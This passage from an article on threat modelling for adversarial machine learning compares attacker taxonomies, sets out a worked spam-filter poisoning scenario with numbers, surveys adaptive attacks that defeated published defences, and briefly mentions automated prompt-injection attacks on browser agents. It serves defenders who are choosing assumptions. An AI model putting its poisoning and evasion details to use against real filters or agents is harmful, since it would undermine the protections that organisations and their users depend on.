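| Algorithm | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Instances | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Leverage | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the nine papers tested the effect of varying the attacker's knowledge of the algorithm, but only two varied knowledge of the features and only three varied leverage. Yet Suciu and colleagues found that feature knowledge and leverage were the most promising dimensions for defending the malware detector. Most of the omissions came from attacks that relied on an unstated assumption that the attacker could see and change every feature. That assumption is natural for an attacker editing a digital image, but it does not hold for one who can only post tweets about a software flaw.

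Unstated assumptions weaken defences too. RONI rejects training examples that individually cause errors, which assumes that poison does visible harm. In 97 successful StingRay attacks on the malware detector, RONI caught none of the poisoned apps. A version that measured each example's effect on the target reversed 15% of the misclassifications, but a defender can use it only after learning what the attacker was targeting.

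### The same spammer in four specifications

Other papers divide the attacker's abilities differently. A spammer targeting a company's email filter is a useful example for comparing their schemes. The spammer knows that the company uses SpamBayes and retrains it every Monday, and has a collection of mail from similar businesses. The spammer can send 100 messages a week, which employees will label as spam before the filter trains on them. An automatic reply from the sales address reveals whether a message reached the inbox.

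FAIL represents the word features as R, SpamBayes as A′, the collected mail as S′ and the words of the spammer's own messages as W. The 100 messages and the number of tests are budgets, and FAIL does not represent Monday.

In the US government's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers:

- training data control;
- testing data control;
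- model control;
- source code control;
- query access;
- label limit, which is really a restriction, since it means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples.

The spammer controls some training and testing data, has query access and is subject to a label limit. The taxonomy classifies attacker knowledge only as white-box, grey-box or black-box. The spammer is a grey-box attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues refer readers to FAIL for that category. Their white-box attacker may also know which defences are in place, which FAIL does not include.

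The list for generative systems has four capabilities: training data control, query access, model control and resource control. Resource control means altering documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. If the company replaced SpamBayes with a language model that read each email, the spammer's influence over test data would count as resource control. The list describes query access in more detail, including whether the attacker can adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities of words. It omits the label limit, although developers also train language models on people's ratings.

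Bitton and colleagues give a more detailed list of eleven kinds of access and eight kinds of knowledge. They distinguish queries that return scores from queries that return only a decision, which are the kind the spammer can make. The spammer also has algorithm knowledge, general knowledge of the task, access to surrogate data and access to raw data. But they use "access" for both reading and writing. Their poisoning attacks require training-data access in order to insert examples, while one of their privacy attacks lists the same requirement even though the attacker only needs to know some of the data. Training-data access therefore covers both the spammer, who can add mail but not read the archive, and an employee who can read the archive but not add to it. They also usefully include access to validation data, which the other schemes omit and which the company uses to check a new model.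 An attacker who could alter those data might get a poisoned filter approved.

The most compact scheme comes from Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, who describe an attacker as a tuple (K, C, O). K is the attacker's estimate of the model, C the set of changes the attacker can make, and O the objective. The attack on an input x is the change

α* = arg max g(x, α), over all α that C permits

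where g measures how well the change serves O according to the model in K. This is precise enough to calculate what the attacker will do. But it covers only attacks on a finished model, so the spammer's 100 training messages have no place in it.

| Item | Suciu and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Bitton and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known features | yes | mentioned under grey-box | only through knowledge of the data | part of K |
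| Known training data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Query access | as a budget | yes | yes, by type of response | no |
| Writable features | yes | no | no, apart from sensor data | yes |
| Amount of poisoned data | as a budget | no | no | no |
| Control of labels | assumed absent in StingRay | yes | yes | no |
| Retraining policy | no | no | no | no |

None of the four schemes has an entry for the retraining policy, although three of the papers mention retraining. Bitton and colleagues describe frequent retraining as normal in production systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that detectors in industrial plants often retrain on operating data, which lets an attacker imitate faulty sensors in advance. Suciu and colleagues mention regular updates as a way to deliver poisoned data. A spammer who knows about the Monday retraining and one who does not would have the same description in all four schemes.

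### Inferring the attacker from the attack

Choi and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, a defender cannot determine the specification from one observed attack. Even if the defender knows two of K, C and O, some value of the third always makes the observed attack optimal. For example, a spammer who adds only the word "invoice" may believe that this word has the best score, or may be using a template that allows no other addition. The email is the same whether the spammer's information or control explains the choice.

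Observing more attacks helps if the model is nonlinear, because the best change then depends on the input. In tests on artificial data with a quadratic model, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's capabilities and objectives almost exactly. They recovered knowledge less accurately, scoring between 0.46 and 0.50 with 12 features on a scale where 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess and 1 is exact. Increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly improved this score. Capabilities were also harder to recover from real data on handwritten digits, where the score was between 0.19 and 0.49.

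Reconstructing an attacker's beliefs can help a defender even when the reconstruction is inexact. In cases where knowing the attacker's actual beliefs would have improved a defence, using the inferred beliefs gave about 90% to 100% of that improvement. However, the possible improvements were modest, and the method assumes that the defender already knows the general form of the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and objective.

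### A complete specification for the spam filter

A full specification must combine these lists and add the retraining policy. The specification below describes a spammer who wants to deliver an advertisement and block a competitor's bid. The company receives 10,000 ordinary messages a week, half of them spam.

| Information | What the spammer knows |
|---|---|
| Features | The filter scores individual words |
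| Algorithm | SpamBayes' formula and default settings |
| Parameters | No current word scores |
| Training data | The spammer's own messages, and 5,000 emails from similar companies |
| Future mail | About half the words in the competitor's next bid |
| Feedback | Whether a message reached the sales inbox, for up to 20 messages a week |
| Retraining policy | The filter trains from scratch every Monday on the previous week's mail |
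| Defences | Nobody screens the training data |

| Control | What the spammer can do |
|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Add up to 100 messages a week, including any tests |
| Content of training data | Use any words, at any length |
| Labels | None; employees label all these messages as spam |
| Test data | Write the advertisement, but not anyone else's mail |
| Writable features | Change words in the subject and body, but keep the sales pitch |
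| Timing | Send messages at any time |
| Training process | No access to the code, the model or the data used to check it |

This spammer can poison the filter with emails full of dictionary words, target the bid with a smaller set of words, or disguise the advertisement by trial and error. Changing a single line changes these options, as SpamBayes' scoring formula shows.

| Line changed | New value | Result |
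|---|---|---|
| Labels | Mail that nobody reports counts as legitimate | The spammer can make words look innocent. After 100 harmless messages, a word seen in ten spams and no legitimate mail falls from 0.95 to 0.10. |
| Amount of training data | None; the filter trains on a fixed archive | Poisoning is impossible, but the spammer can still disguise the advertisement. |
| Future mail | Nothing about the bid | The spammer cannot aim at the bid, but the dictionary attack still works. |
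| Parameters | Every word score | The spammer can plan the disguise without sending tests. |
| Retraining policy | The filter trains on the last 50 weeks | A week of poison raises a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages a week to only 0.17, instead of 0.90. Reaching 0.90 takes about 5,000 messages. |

Some changes also alter the value of other lines. Suppose the filter trains only on the first 200 words of each message. It then trains on at most 20,000 words from the spammer's 100 messages. Poisoning a word seen in ten legitimate messages takes 16 attack messages, so the spammer can poison at most 1,250 such words. The spammer can no longer poison a whole dictionary and needs to know which words matter to the company. The attack on the bid is unaffected if the words the spammer can guess fit within the 200-word limit.

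Retraining changes the value of feedback in a similar way. Suppose the spammer discovers that a word seen in 10 legitimate messages helps the advertisement get through, and then uses the word in 20 test messages. Employees label those messages as spam, and on Monday the filter trains on them. The word's score rises from 0.05 to 0.66, so it now counts against the advertisement. The spammer has to use the discovery before Monday or start the search again.

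## How much knowledge and control to assume

The company can't verify most of what that specification attributes to the spammer, so it has to decide how much knowledge and control to assume. If it assumes too little, a better-informed spammer will get past a filter that passed all its tests. If it assumes too much, it may pay for protection against an attacker who doesn't exist, or conclude that no filter is worth running.

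### The case for a strong attacker

Security engineers usually start from a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. As Nelson puts it, a system's security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Modern cryptographers publish encryption algorithms and keep only the key secret. Huang and colleagues recommend that designers of learning systems likewise assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

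The principle guards against the sudden loss of protection when a secret gets out. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 review of evasion attacks, describes two such cases. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned, and outside researchers showed that an attacker could use those outputs to evade the model. At Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, leaked information would have let an attacker download details of the company's models.

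Nelson adds a principle of conservative design, which is to avoid assuming unnecessary limits on the attacker's information or control. Nelson learned this from an early project at Duke University that trained neural networks to recognise landmines from metal-detector readings. Nelson judged the networks by how well they recognised existing mines, without considering that manufacturers could redesign the mines to avoid detection.

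### Thirteen defences that failed

Research on image classifiers provides the best-known evidence for assuming a strong attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported attacks that got past seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Many of the defences had made the gradient useless for finding the classifier's errors but had not removed the errors.

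Researchers responded by testing more defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got past all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defences provided no extra protection.

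In one of the 13 defenses, each layer of a neural network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. But the misclassified images still exist, and an attacker can search for them without a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that methods designed for attackers who can only query a model sometimes work better than gradient-based ones, even for an attacker who has the whole model.

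None of the 13 defences relied on secrecy, although their failures are often taken as evidence against it. Their designers claimed that each could withstand an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, and either published the code or supplied it on request. But they tested the defences with attacks that made poor use of that knowledge. Many had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and well-known tools, but had to tune them to each defence by hand.

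The attacks stayed within the limits on image changes that each defence claimed to withstand, so they succeeded without any extra control. Later evaluations, including Chen and colleagues' tests of browser agents, have continued to show that attacks tailored to a system can do much better than fixed ones.

### The case for realistic limits

Nelson also warns against assuming an attacker without limits, because analysing one "reveals little about a learning system's behavior against realistic attackers" and can make learning look hopeless. If the attacker writes all the training data, for instance, every algorithm fails and the designer has no basis for choosing between them.

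Even a less extreme test can rank defences badly. Suppose one filter stops 95% of simple attacks and 10% of expert ones, while another stops 80% of simple attacks and 40% of expert ones. A test that uses only expert attacks favours the second filter. But if experts launch 1% of attacks, the first filter stops about 94% of all attacks and the second about 80%. The second is better only if experts launch more than a third of attacks, assuming every attack does equal harm. Experts can sell their tools to everyone else, which would quickly raise the share of expert attacks.

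The main evidence about what attackers do comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then examined a commercial phishing detector that compares images of web pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The others were unlike anything in the training data. The tricks on these 100 pages were simple, such as blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or changing the style of the company's name (25), and phishers have used some of them for decades.

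The sample could have missed sophisticated attacks because it contained only pages on which the detector's result was uncertain. A good gradient attack might make the detector rate a page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that attackers don't use gradients, but the pages do show that some attackers get results without them.

Attackers may also lack the feedback that many published attacks require. Facebook's system for stopping spam has four layers, which look for automated behaviour, illegitimate access to accounts, suspicious activity and prohibited content, in that order. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and identical posts may get different responses. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary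 users can't tell what it decided, when or why. Network intrusion detectors also give attackers little feedback, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), because outsiders can't obtain their gradients or easily query them.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include the resources an attack requires, and that counting queries is a poor way to measure them. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get each one past seven detectors. The winning pair used 320 queries but finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did. Another contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says that optimising one adversarial input is cheap for a criminal business compared with building a tool that produces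 varied attacks with no recognisable pattern.

An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best, whereas a researcher would use the gradient to choose changes. Such searches may also take less work than they did in 2022. Chen and colleagues used a program to revise failed injections against browser agents, which automated the kind of trial and error that took the phishing contestants days.

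### What could serve as a learner's key

Kerckhoffs' principle works well in cryptography because only a cipher's key needs to be secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The key is also random, so knowing the rest of the system doesn't help anyone guess it. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep using the same cipher.

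A learning system has several secrets that could serve as a key. The random seed used in training is the most like one, since it is random and easy to replace. But the seed often has little effect on the trained model, as with PDFrate's random forest or an SVM. Attacks can also transfer between neural networks with different weights, so an attacker may not need the seed.

A designer could instead add randomness when the system makes each decision. Suppose a filter chooses one of ten classifiers at random for every message, and an advertisement gets past six of them. Each copy has a 60% chance of arriving, so a spammer who sends three copies has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. The spammer doesn't need to know which classifier the filter will choose. A spammer who has all ten classifiers can also design the advertisement to evade the average of the classifiers' scores, a standard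 technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

Randomising a filter's decisions makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial. An attacker can find out with one test whether a fixed filter blocks a message, but needs about 100 tests to distinguish a 60% chance of getting through a randomised filter from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence. Biggio and others had recommended randomised classifiers for this reason, but Nelson noted in 2010 that nobody knew whether they were provably harder to evade.

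Suciu and colleagues report that the security industry often relies on secret features rather than secret algorithms. In their tests, secret features helped protect an Android malware detector. PDFrate's secret features, however, gave it almost no protection.

The malware result may overstate the value of secrecy, because the attacker in that experiment ignored the missing features and made no queries to find out about them. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin et al. needed only a few hundred queries to work out how a system processed its inputs before passing them to the model. Recovering half a million app features would be much harder, but the attacker might need only the ones that affect a particular app.

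Features are also hard to replace. A designer can choose any random number as a key, but a feature has to help distinguish malware from harmless software, so an expert attacker may guess it. If the feature list leaks, the designer may not have equally informative features to use instead.

Private training data have a similar weakness. An attacker can train a surrogate model on similar examples, and attacks developed this way still worked about a quarter of the time against the malware detector. The company also can't replace its data as it would a key, because a filter trained on a new sample of the same kind of mail will be much the same.

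The noise used in differential privacy is more like a key. It is random, the designer can draw new noise each time, and a theorem limits what an attacker who doesn't know the noise can learn about individual training records. But the theorem does not prevent attackers from evading or poisoning the model.

Even a weak secret can make an attack require more effort. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle if the designer also knows what will happen when the secret gets out. Hiding 40% of the malware detector's features reduced the attacker's success rate from 50% to 12%, but the designer should be prepared for a 50% rate if the attacker learns the hidden features.

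### Different assumptions for different components

The case for assuming the worst is stronger for an attacker's information than for their control. A company can't take back a leaked list of features, and may never find out that someone has copied it. Write access is easier to limit and check. The company can restrict who can change the training archive, record changes and restore an earlier version.

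Assumptions about control should therefore start with who can write to each part of the pipeline, including people outside the company. Anyone can send an email, post a comment or buy an expired domain, so a designer should assume that attackers will do so. The designer has less reason to assume that a stranger can relabel the company's mail, unless its users supply the labels or an attacker could plausibly take over an employee's account.

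Reasonable assumptions about information also depend on where the model runs.

| | Filter on a company's server | Model inside a phone app | Language model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Assume known | Assume known | Known |
| Parameters | Attacker estimates them with a surrogate | Attacker may extract them from the app | Known exactly |
| Training data | Attacker has similar data | Attacker has similar data | Often partly known, because much of it comes from the web |
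| Queries | Limited, and the company can log them | Unlimited if the model runs on the phone | Unlimited and private |
| Who can influence training | Anyone whose mail enters the training data | Depends on how the developer updates the model | Anyone whose text the developer collects |

Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and others, which found that 41% of the machine learning mobile apps it examined did nothing to protect their models. Attackers ordinarily have complete knowledge of a language model's parameters if its weights can be downloaded. Anyone can compute the model's gradients and test attacks without the developer noticing. They can change the weights of their own copy but not of a copy on someone else's server, so an attacker who wants to manipulate another company's agent still has to reach it through something the agent reads.

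The company running that agent may have trained the model further or added a separate filter without outsiders knowing. The system can therefore be partly secret even if the underlying model is public. Conversely, a company may run a secret model behind a well-known, open-source preprocessor.

### Testing at several strengths

A designer can test several attackers instead of choosing one and plot the results, as Biggio and Roli recommend for perturbation budgets. The plot, often called a security curve, shows the attacker's strength on the horizontal axis and the damage, or the system's remaining accuracy, on the vertical axis. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) argues that most real attackers have partial knowledge, and a curve can include these cases.

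Huang and colleagues plot the damage from the dictionary attack as the attacker's share of the training mail rises from zero to 10%. Their plot for the traffic detector has the amount of chaff on the horizontal axis, from zero to 50%, and a separate line for each of the three attackers, who have different levels of knowledge. Each line shows the effect of more control, and the differences between lines at the same amount of chaff show the effect of more information.

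Apruzzese and colleagues praise another example, in which Barradas and others test FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic. The first attackers don't know that FlowLens exists, and they fail. Later ones know more and can do more. Papers rarely report failed attacks, but designers can learn from them how much an attacker has to know before there is a threat.

The main objection to this approach is that it requires too many experiments. Testing three levels of each of FAIL's four dimensions in every combination would take 81. Suciu and colleagues mostly varied one dimension at a time, which reduced the number to 11 for each system, but testing the malware detector still took 18,887 attacks. Varying one dimension at a time can also miss interactions, such as a limit on message length that makes knowledge of the company's vocabulary more useful.

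The attacks also have to be strong at every point on the curve. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, so a careful tester may have to design a new one for each level of knowledge. If the tester uses the same weak attack throughout, the whole curve will overstate the system's security.

One sign of this problem is that better-informed attackers do worse, as one did in the PDFrate experiment. Suciu and colleagues suggest that success may not always rise with knowledge. When they counted every poisoning attempt on the photograph classifier, including those the attacker would have abandoned, 76% succeeded with 70% of the training data known and 74% with all of it known. With 100 targets, that difference could easily be due to chance. If a drop is not due to chance, the tester can correct for it by crediting each attacker with the best result achieved by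 anyone with the same or less knowledge and control.

The choice of range can also change which system looks better. Nelson found that the robust traffic detector, Antidote, was less effective than the original on clean data but much more effective on poisoned data. The original detector could look better in a plot that stopped at very small amounts of chaff, but Antidote would look better in one that included larger amounts. A designer who chooses the range after seeing the results can end it just before the preferred system fails.

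The specification is a better starting point for choosing which attacker strengths to test. A spammer who can add 100 messages to a week's 10,000 controls about 1% of the training data, so the curve needs several points below and around 1%. For SpamBayes, a plot with points only at zero, 5% and 10% would show that the filter fails, but not that it is already unusable at 1%. Extending the curve until the system fails shows how far the attacker's strength can be underestimated before the error matters.
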